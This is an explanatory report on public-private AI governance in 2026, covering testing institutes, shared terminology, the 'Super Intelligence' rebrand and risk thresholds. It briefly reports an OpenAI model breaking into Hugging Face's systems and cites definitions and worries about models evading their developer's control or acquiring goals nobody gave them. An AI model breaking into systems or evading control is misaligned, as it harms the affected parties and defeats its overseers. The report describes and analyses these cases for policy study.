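# Public-private collaboration on AI governance: shared vocabulary, incentives and joint forums

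## The bodies involved and what each depends on the others for

Public-private collaboration on AI governance is work that governments and companies do jointly on AI rules, tests or information, whether or not the law requires it. Most of it concerns general-purpose models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and software agents, which a few companies build at great expense. A typical case is the testing framework that the Trump administration finalised in August 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that the government asks companies for previews of powerful new models before their public release. Companies supply the models and government specialists examine them. No law obliges companies to take part.

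Joint work is the mark of collaboration, and it separates the term from four neighbours: regulation, self-regulation, lobbying and government purchasing.

Regulation means the state writes a rule and can punish whoever breaks it. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, developers of the most capable models must test them for severe risks, and the European Commission can fine a developer that does not. Regulation and collaboration can overlap. The testing duty is regulation, but the Commission worked with companies, academics and civil society to draft a code of practice on how to comply.

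In self-regulation, companies write the rules and police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, classed the White House accord of September 2026 as self-regulation. That seems right even though the president hosted the signing, because the six signatories are to do the policing.

Lobbying is an attempt by a company or its allies to change what the state decides. A May 2026 draft of a US executive order would have given the government 90 days with a new model before release. Trump put off signing it, and the version he signed in June allows 30 days. Craig McDonogh, founder of Ethicore Advisors, attributes the delay to industry pushback, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

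When a government buys AI systems, it can use the contract as leverage over developers. A blueprint for federal AI rules on OpenAI's website includes a "procurement gate", a condition that developers would have to meet before agencies buy from them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists the gate among several requirements that have prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state.

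### The parties

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China has several, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. A developer trains the model, runs most of the tests on it, and usually decides when to release it and to whom. Anthropic, for example, withheld its model Mythos from public use because of safety concerns, as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Mythos belongs to a class of models that find security flaws in software unusually quickly.

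Ministries set policy, and regulators apply the law to particular companies. The United States has no dedicated AI regulator, so the work falls to the Commerce Department, several White House offices and the intelligence agencies. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the bodies that would deal with harmful uses of frontier models. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator.

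AI safety institutes are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI and advise government. Britain set one up in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and counts similar bodies in ten other countries. The American one is a unit of the Commerce Department that has had several names and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

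CAISI is in poor shape. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. One director lasted days and the next a few months, and it has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its findings. The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan to move three of them there altogether, which a White House official attributed to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Closeness to the president might bring the centre money and attention, as some critics think, but its findings could also change to suit the industry, as others fear.

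Standards bodies write the technical documents that turn a general duty into a procedure someone can follow and check. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does this worldwide. CEN and CENELEC write European standards to support the AI Act, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, does this work in the United States. Company engineers sit on many of the committees because few other people know the systems well enough to write procedures for them.

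Independent evaluators, such as the British firm Apollo Research, test models or check what companies claim about them, from outside both the developer and the state. They need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and some also take the developer's money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes avoiding this financial dependence by having the US government give the work to research centres it already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts restrict what they may do for anyone else.

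Civil society covers non-profit groups, unions, rights organisations and others that represent neither the state nor business. These groups have no frontier models and no legal powers, so they work through publicity and the courts. Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, who took the White House's interest in overseeing tests as an admission that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". Another non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, joined a law firm in suing OpenAI after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Campaigners and litigants depend on what companies and governments disclose, or on what leaks.

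### What companies know and governments do not

Frontier developers know much more about their models than outsiders do, which economists call information asymmetry. They hold the models, the training records and the test results, and they employ most of the people who can interpret those results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in the industry. It reported that outsiders know too little about how companies acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach that uses the industry's expertise, requires companies to publish information, and has someone independent check their claims.

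Checking an unreleased AI model is hard because the model sits on its developer's servers, and in a voluntary scheme a tester sees it only if the developer agrees. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News draws a comparison with car crash tests, which the US road-safety agency runs before sharing the data with the public and setting national standards. That agency doesn't depend on carmakers for access in the same way, because it can buy the cars it tests.

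The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them, and Anthropic had already withheld one, Mythos 5.1. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports a US official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The administration reversed itself in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of American companies and on the US government not objecting.

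Some of this dependence is a matter of choice. Parliament could pass a law giving the British institute a right of access, and Congress could give CAISI a larger budget, which OpenAI has asked policymakers to do. The British institute is handicapped by paying less than private firms, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it has still recruited top technical people. More money and legal rights would considerably narrow the gap between government testers and developers. They probably wouldn't close it, because a developer works on its model throughout training, while government testers under the American scheme get up to 30 days.

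### What governments have and companies do not

Companies, in turn, most plainly lack legal power. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, as Stan notes. By July, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October its AI task force told developers that they must report security incidents. A developer can hold back its own model but not a competitor's, which helps to explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on governments in September to "pace the frontier", and why he described the White House accord as only "a start".

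Governments also hold classified information about threats. A company can see how people misuse its own products, but generally not what a hostile state's hackers are preparing or which weaknesses in power grids and banks most worry the intelligence services. The June 2026 executive order draws on this kind of knowledge by directing national security agencies to build classified tests of a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. A model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before the first outside organisations receive it.

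This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to see how the government tests models, which is much the same complaint some of them make about companies. The order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the voluntary framework that goes with the order was still unpublished a month after its completion.

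Finally, companies lack a public mandate. An engineer can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but a company has no standing to decide on the public's behalf whether everyone else should bear that risk in return for the model's benefits. Voters can remove a government that makes this decision badly.

A developer that judges the risk alone is therefore assessing its own work, with an incomplete picture of the threat and no authority over its rivals. A government that judges it alone has the authority and the threat reports but lacks the model. Even if they pooled what they have, they would still need some knowledge that nobody has yet. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, which means that even a tester with full access and good threat intelligence may be unsure what a score means.

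### A declaration and a launch decision

The two sides have to write different kinds of statements. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration in favour of "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". The declaration contained no concrete commitments (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026), and critics thought it too generic to protect the public (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, 2026).

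A hypothetical release team at a frontier developer is a week from launching a new model. In ten attempts at breaking into a simulated company network, the model succeeded three times, while the previous model succeeded once. Company policy requires extra safeguards for any model that would give attackers "substantial" help, so the team must decide whether three out of ten is substantial. Ten attempts are too few to tell them much. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%, and the improvement on the old model could easily be luck. The team could run a few hundred more attempts, which would take time. It could give the model better tools, as a real attacker would, which might raise the score. Or it could launch on schedule with closer monitoring and hope that this is enough. A competitor may also be about to release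 a similar model.

The terms in the declaration do not help the team choose. A model can be "secure", meaning nobody can steal it, and still be very good at breaking into other people's networks. If it is also "robust", meaning it performs equally well under unfamiliar conditions, it may carry out those attacks equally well under unfamiliar conditions. Whether the model is "trustworthy" is roughly what the team is trying to find out.

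Eighty-six governments with very different aims were never going to agree on an acceptable success rate for simulated break-ins, so it would be unfair to blame the diplomats for not setting one. But somebody has to choose that rate, and at present that person usually works for the developer and is under pressure from an approaching launch date. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster testing of models and that the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. Staff had raised concerns about the models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company ignored them.

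### Chronology

Companies and non-profits began this work seven years before governments held their first summit on it.

- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft found the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies and non-profits.
- July 2023: Seven American companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work.
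- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- November 2024: Nine countries and the European Union launch a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.
- February 2025: The United States and Britain decline to sign the Paris summit's declaration.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
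- February 2026: Governments endorse the New Delhi declaration.
- June 2026: Trump signs the executive order on early government access to frontier models.
- September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.

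## What a shared vocabulary is and why it is missing

Two parties can use the same word without agreeing on enough to act on it. The 86 governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, for example, agreed that AI should be "robust", but not on what makes a model robust, how anyone would check, or what should happen to a model that fails.

### Four levels of agreement

A shared vocabulary requires agreement on definitions, measurement and consequences. Parties that agree on a definition agree on what a term covers. If they also agree on measurement, they would run the same test on a given model and interpret the result in the same way. Agreement on consequences means that they accept what has to happen next, whether that is a delay, a report to a regulator or nothing. Using the same label usually matters least, since people who use different names can cooperate once they know they mean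 the same thing.

To anyone without a security clearance, the "covered frontier model" of the June 2026 executive order is only a label.

European and Californian law are closer to a shared vocabulary. Both put extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and both measure power by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26, ten times as many. A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations must therefore notify the European Commission, test the model for severe risks and report serious incidents under the EU law, but California's law does not apply because the model doesn't count as a frontier model there.

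The two jurisdictions both measure models by training computation and have roughly the same aim, but they set different thresholds and attach different consequences to crossing them. Training computation may also be a poor measure. Regulators like it because it is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### Why vague words help at the signing and hurt afterwards

In 1989, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer explained how people cooperate without full agreement. They studied an early twentieth-century natural history museum in Berkeley, whose biologists relied on trappers and amateur collectors for specimens. A labelled skin was evidence of how animals adapt to their surroundings for a biologist, and a few dollars for a trapper. They could still cooperate because each could use the same skin for his own purposes. Star and Griesemer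 called such things boundary objects. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) describes them as flexible enough to adapt to each community and robust enough to keep a common identity.

Groups can agree on a term while meaning different things by it. "Trustworthy AI" might mean accurate products to a company, fair treatment to a rights group and freedom from foreign tampering to a defence ministry. This ambiguity is useful during a negotiation. When delegations can't agree on a narrow term, the drafters choose a broader one that each delegation can interpret in its own way, so there is a text to sign. It becomes a problem later, when an official has to decide whether a particular model complies. Nearly every model complies under someone's interpretation, and the text gives the official no basis for choosing between interpretations.

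The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, insisted that collectors record where and when they caught each animal, in a set format. Trappers could hold any view of evolution as long as they recorded these details. The cooperation depended on a small amount of precision where one group's work fed into another's, which summit declarations lack.

Lasser-Chere and her co-authors add a less benign type, the "counterfeit" boundary object. The parties to a genuine boundary object know that their readings of a word differ, whereas here each believes that the other reads it the same way. In a hypothetical case, a developer promises a safety institute "access" to its next model before release. The institute sets aside three weeks for its engineers to work on the model with the safeguards switched off, but the developer means a login to the finished product two days before launch. Neither side has lied,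 but they could have negotiated the terms in advance had they known that they differed.

### How differently people use the words

People in the field disagree even about what "artificial intelligence" means. Krafft and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI researchers and reviewed published policy documents in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*. The researchers favoured definitions based on a system's technical function, while the policy documents tended to compare machines with human thinking and behaviour. The choice affects which systems a definition covers. One based on function includes the ordinary software that already screens job applicants, while one based on human likeness fits machines that may exist later.

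American state governments offer a more recent comparison. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran 64 search queries for each of the 50 states and found 31 with a committee studying AI, of which 18 had published a report. They recorded every risk each report mentions, however briefly, and compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents.

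| Risk | Share of research documents that mention it | Share of state reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Worse performance for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |

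Chance would not easily explain the difference between the two patterns (p = 0.015), but the comparison is rough. With only 18 reports, each one accounts for more than five percentage points. The research documents were also bound to mention more risks, because the repository's compilers chose documents that set out to classify them. Still, the gap between none of 18 and nearly half is large. A state official and a safety researcher who both promise to "reduce AI risk" would be working from quite different lists of risks, and their public statements might not reveal the difference.

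The reports also leave important terms undefined. Some never define AI, and Oregon's committee listed finding a definition as part of its purpose. Many use "high-risk", "misuse" or "transparency" without explaining how to recognise them, and one simply recommends enacting protections "against misuse of AI". Migineishvili and colleagues argue that this vagueness often led committees to recommend more deliberation, more data or more committees. That may be right, but committees could also have written vaguely because their members couldn't agree on what to do.

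Neither study shows that differing word use causes the parties' disagreements, and the best evidence suggests that it mostly doesn't. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme that has hosted many leading AI researchers and executives. They used three language models to break each guest's opinions on AI risk into premises, and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a clash that would remain even if the pair settled everything else.

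In the debate over whether AI threatens human existence, 7,526 pairs disagreed. Beliefs about causes made up 40% of the roots of these disagreements, forecasts 26%, current facts 19%, values 11%, and definitions about 4%. On jobs, forecasts and causes together accounted for about 86%, and definitions for almost nothing. Definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where people dispute what counts as a genuine relationship, but the sample was small and the effect was not statistically significant. In that debate, about three quarters of the optimist–pessimist pairs did not contradict each other, because the two sides were making claims about different things.

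The method probably misses some disputes over words. Podcast guests leave about 40% of their definitions unstated, so the software has to infer them, and most of the paired speakers never had the chance to discover that they meant different things. But two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. A bigger limit for governance is that Koçak and colleagues studied podcast conversations. A regulator deciding whether a law applies to a particular product needs a more precise definition of "AI" than two guests arguing about whether AI will kill everyone.

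### The EU–US list and the OECD definition

The European Union and the United States tried to write a shared dictionary of AI terms. Their joint Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021, gave the work to experts from government and research institutes. The first edition, published in May 2023, defined 65 terms, with references to laws, official documents and scholarly work. According to the second edition of the council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2024, a four-week public call for comments brought in 34 contributions. The experts gave most weight to proposals that came with authoritative references and a clear case for improvement. They amended 24 terms and added 13.

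Nobody commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an "emerging consensus". This is weak evidence, since the 34 contributors might have had no opinion on a term or no time to comment. The experts also discarded comments on terms they had marked as "pending" because no law or official document had yet defined them, although they later reviewed those terms among themselves. This was a sensible way to finish a list, but it gave outsiders less say over terms that particularly needed an agreed definition.

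The list only defines terms. It defines accuracy, for example, as how close an estimate comes to the true value. A hospital buying a diagnostic system would still have to decide how accurate the system must be, which patients to test it on, and whether to reject it if it falls short. The list did not require developers to change anything, which helps explain how the experts could agree on so much of it. The April 2024 meeting was the council's last before Donald Trump returned to office, and when his administration needed a definition in 2026, it used an older one.

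For "AI system", the experts had borrowed the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. It is the closest the field has to a common definition. The OECD adopted the original version in 2019, and Congress put it into federal law almost word for word the following year. The OECD revised the text in 2023. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI follow the revised text, as did Colorado's 2024 AI law, but US federal law still uses the 2019 wording.

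The federal definition covers machine-based systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The revised OECD text has "explicit or implicit objectives" instead, adds "content" to the list of outputs, and requires that the system infer from its input how to produce them. A few cases show what the changes do:

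- A chatbot writes a poem. The revised text covers this plainly, because a poem is content. Under the federal wording a lawyer would have to argue that the poem is a series of predicted words, which is technically fair but an odd thing to have to say.
- A spreadsheet forecasts a shop's sales with a fixed formula. It makes predictions for an objective that a human chose, so the federal wording seems to include it. On the revised text it probably falls outside, since a fixed formula infers nothing about how to produce its output, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude simple prediction systems of this sort.
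- A software agent picks up a goal during training that nobody gave it. Safety researchers worry about this case a great deal, and "human-defined objectives" describes it badly.

Most commercial systems fall under both versions, so the difference will seldom decide a case. The OECD definition has spread because it is broad and imposes no duties by itself. Each legislature can adopt the wording and then attach its own duties to whatever part of the field it wants to regulate, so two countries can define AI the same way and have AI laws with almost nothing else in common.

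### Executive Order 14434 and "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that changed the label and left the definition alone. Wiley (2026), a law firm, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, sets out its terms. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Statutes, regulations, contracts and grants that already exist keep the old words. (The companies' White House accord, which Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, covers alongside the order, is a separate document.)

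The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence. Trump's January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) used the same statutory clause to define "AI". Legally, the government therefore renamed the category without changing what it covers.

Trump pitched the name to the UN General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then put "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence" to a vote on his social network, where the winner took 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order cites no other consultation, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House argues that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence and that a name from the 1950s no longer fits. This argument has some merit, given what the systems can now do, but some experts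 call the new term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

The label change is a problem because the industry was already using the term for something else. AI companies write "superintelligence" as one word and generally mean a hypothetical system that surpasses humans. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. The White House, meanwhile, has launched a "Super Intelligence" competition for schoolchildren.

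The overlap could do damage in legislation. In the week that Giella's article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. In the industry's sense of the word, the ban would stop companies from building a machine that they may or may not be close to building, but in the order's sense it would outlaw email spam filters, because they are machine-based systems that make decisions for a human-defined objective. Nobody would misread Sanders that way today. But a court would find it harder to interpret a carelessly drafted statute in ten years, and a foreign official would find it harder to tell from a federal press release which of the two the United States was promising to control.

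Other parts of government have resisted. The next day, Newsom signed an order that keeps California's state agencies using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that from 2027 Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near real superintelligence. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy", but Giella found both terms on federal websites. The State Department describes its Pax Silica supply chain initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times later on the same page. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed from one office had "AI" in their names.

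The government has also applied the new wording retroactively. Its site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists a July 2025 order under the heading "The American SI Stack". The Federal Register version concerned "American AI technology packages", so a researcher who searches it for "SI" will find nothing.

Wiley expects practical problems because future federal guidance and tenders will use "SI", while international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes all use "AI". A contractor searching new tenders for "AI" could miss a requirement labelled "SI", even though the legal category is identical. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun to change its communications.

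The new label came with the old definition, but the definition may change too. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, laws that now cover ordinary software might no longer cover it.

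### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

The British and American institutes that test advanced AI models have both dropped "safety" from their names. In ordinary engineering, safety means protection from accidents and security means protection from attackers. In AI, "safety" had come to cover biased decisions, offensive output, help with making bombs, and systems that escape human control. The word was a boundary object, a term that different groups share but interpret differently, which was useful while governments were founding institutes. Its breadth also meant that a politician who disliked one item could object to the whole list.

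Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. But it also kept working on how to control AI systems, which has little to do with security in the usual sense. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research into making AI systems behave as people intend.

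The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for dangers in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses and to resist foreign rules that would burden American companies. The centre has since been renamed again, and its name now includes "Super Intelligence".

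A British tester and an American one who both say they work on "AI security" therefore overlap on weapons and hacking but differ on much of the rest. The British brief includes fraud against pensioners, while the American one includes the commercial interests of American developers. Ministers chose the priorities and the names together, so the new names did not cause these differences, but partners could see from them where each government was heading. Developers can still ignore an adverse finding from either institute, as they could before 2025.

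### Whether better definitions would improve governance

The case for working on definitions rests on four claims: that the parties use the same words in different ways, that this causes failures which clearer words would prevent, that the parties can agree on clearer words, and that they would then use those words even when doing so was to their disadvantage.

The state reports, the two versions of the OECD text and the federal use of "Super Intelligence" are good evidence that usage differs.

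The evidence that differing usage causes failures is weaker and consists mainly of plausible cases. Lasser-Chere and her co-authors discuss Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 professed love for a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft explained that long conversations could confuse the model, so it limited their length. Lasser-Chere and her co-authors suggest that a more technical description would have pointed engineers towards other remedies, such as automatic checks for unusual output. But they concede that they can't show the wording changed any decision, and that limiting the length was defensible under any description of the problem. Their work is conceptual, and nobody seems to have measured how often a misunderstood word has led a regulator or developer to do the wrong thing.

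Specialists do not put definitions near the top of their list either. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Harmonised terminology was among the priorities that emerged, but not among the ten that participants rated most important. That ranking may understate its importance, because participants ranked sharing information about incidents second, and two companies that count incidents differently will have trouble comparing their numbers. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell security testing and would profit from several of its recommendations, but they have no obvious interest in terminology being ranked low.

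The parties have agreed on definitions that carry no consequences, such as the 65 terms of the EU–US list, but have found it much harder to agree once a duty depends on the wording. A developer whose model sits at 3 × 10^25 operations has a good reason to prefer California's threshold to Europe's, and discussions about terminology are unlikely to change that. For the same reason, the claim that parties would apply a burdensome definition is the weakest of the four. A definition can't force a company to keep its word, though it can make a breach obvious.

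This raises the serious objection that the real conflict is over interests and that talk about vocabulary is a polite way of avoiding it. No glossary would have stopped the White House from asking American developers to keep new models from the British institute. The podcast study gives the objection some support, since so few of the disagreements in it started from definitions. But most started from beliefs about what AI will do, not from values or interests.

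The objection is right about many disputes and wrong about others, depending on what would settle them. In the earlier example, a model broke into a simulated network in three of ten attempts. The developer and a government tester might disagree about that result because the developer counts only attempts without outside tools and the tester counts all of them. That dispute is about measurement, and a written protocol with a few worked examples would settle most of it. Alternatively, both might accept the 30% figure and think it dangerous, but the developer might still want to launch because a competitor is about to. More precise language would not change the developer's mind, but a law, a payment, a threat of liability or a matching promise from the competitor might. They might also agree on the figure but honestly differ over how much harm would result, in which case they need more evidence.

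In practice the categories overlap, because people with an interest in the outcome argue about words. A company that doesn't want a duty will often propose a narrower definition before it opposes the duty openly. Clear definitions still help, because once everyone has agreed what counts, a party that keeps objecting has to say what it objects to, which reveals its interest.

Defenders of ambiguity argue that most signatories would probably not have signed the New Delhi declaration if it had included a test for "robust". Vague words let governments with little in common join the same talks, and some of them may later agree on more. A precise threshold, such as 10^25 operations, also becomes outdated as developers find ways to get more ability out of less computation, and a developer can avoid it by stopping training just below it.

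These are good reasons to leave the precision to a later document instead of abandoning it. The AI Act's duties on severe risk, for example, are broad, which helped it to pass, and the code of practice later supplied the detail. This arrangement depends on somebody having both the job of defining the terms and the power to make the definitions binding, and the New Delhi declaration gave nobody that job.

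## Risk and the point at which it is too high

Engineers and insurers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it the same way. Most people in AI governance accept this definition but disagree about which risks count as "high", "systemic" or "catastrophic", because each term triggers legal duties and has its own test.

The simplest way to combine the two parts is to multiply them. A 1 in 100 chance of ten deaths comes to 0.1 expected deaths, and so does a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths. Many regulators would not treat these as equal, because they tend to weigh one disaster more heavily than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents, and because they can check the first probability against experience but not the second. Two officials who share the definition can therefore rank the same two dangers in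 opposite orders.

### "High-risk" and "systemic risk" in the AI Act

In the AI Act, "high-risk" mostly describes what a system is for. The Act lists eight areas of use, including hiring, education, policing and border control, and names the systems in each that count as high-risk. The legislators judged these categories in advance, so nobody has to estimate a probability for a particular system. A developer can still avoid the label by showing that its system does only a narrow procedural task or otherwise poses no significant risk. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because the legislators were worried about unfair treatment as well as injury.

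Developers of high-risk systems have duties on risk management, data and human oversight, but most do not have to meet them yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation gave systems in the eight areas another 16 months, until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028.

"Systemic risk" applies to general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by their risks and these models by their capabilities, so the term is, confusingly, mostly about capability. A systemic risk must come from "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely. The definition doesn't specify a death toll or a probability, and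 the only related number is the training threshold of 10^25 operations.

*Systemic risk* (Sayssa, 2025) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard is relative, so as the best models improve, an older model could drop below it and still be able to do the same damage. The fixed computation threshold has the opposite fault, since it covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. The EU code of practice focuses on a few named dangers, but leaves each developer to propose the level at which it would no longer accept them.

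### "Catastrophic risk" in California

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has numbers. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

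- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition of risk is incomplete because it specifies how severe an event must be but not how likely. It requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" without giving a figure. The severity threshold also looks negotiated. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly analysed in committee, set it at more than 100 people, and the statute gives no reason for choosing 50. The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, but not the definition of a catastrophic risk.

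The single-incident rule matters more than the numerical threshold. A model that helped fraudsters steal $1 million from each of 2,000 companies in separate attacks would do $2 billion of damage without causing a catastrophe in the legal sense. The rule is defensible because the legislature was aiming at disasters, and other laws cover fraud. But when a rights group talks about the "catastrophic" effect of AI on a community, it usually means harm that accumulates in this way.

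### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Developers mostly define their own risk limits by naming model capabilities. Anthropic published the first such safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. SB 53 now requires any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes its thresholds, but each company still chooses its own.

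The Frontier Model Forum explains the method in a technical report. A developer specifies in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training build and use a biological weapon, and then tests each model for them. The developer judges the risk once, when it writes the framework, and afterwards looks only for the capabilities.

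In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework after a model called Astra neared the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards, as the framework provides, but did not shelve the model. To the developer, a "critical" threshold is the point at which more precautions begin, but an outsider may assume that the developer has to stop there.

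The terms also refer to different scales of harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be "catastrophic" under California law but not "severe" under OpenAI's definition.

OpenAI has since moved towards a different approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The ideal would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risk, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. Unlike a list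 of capabilities, a safety case also needs a stated maximum level of risk.

### Capability, risk and marginal risk

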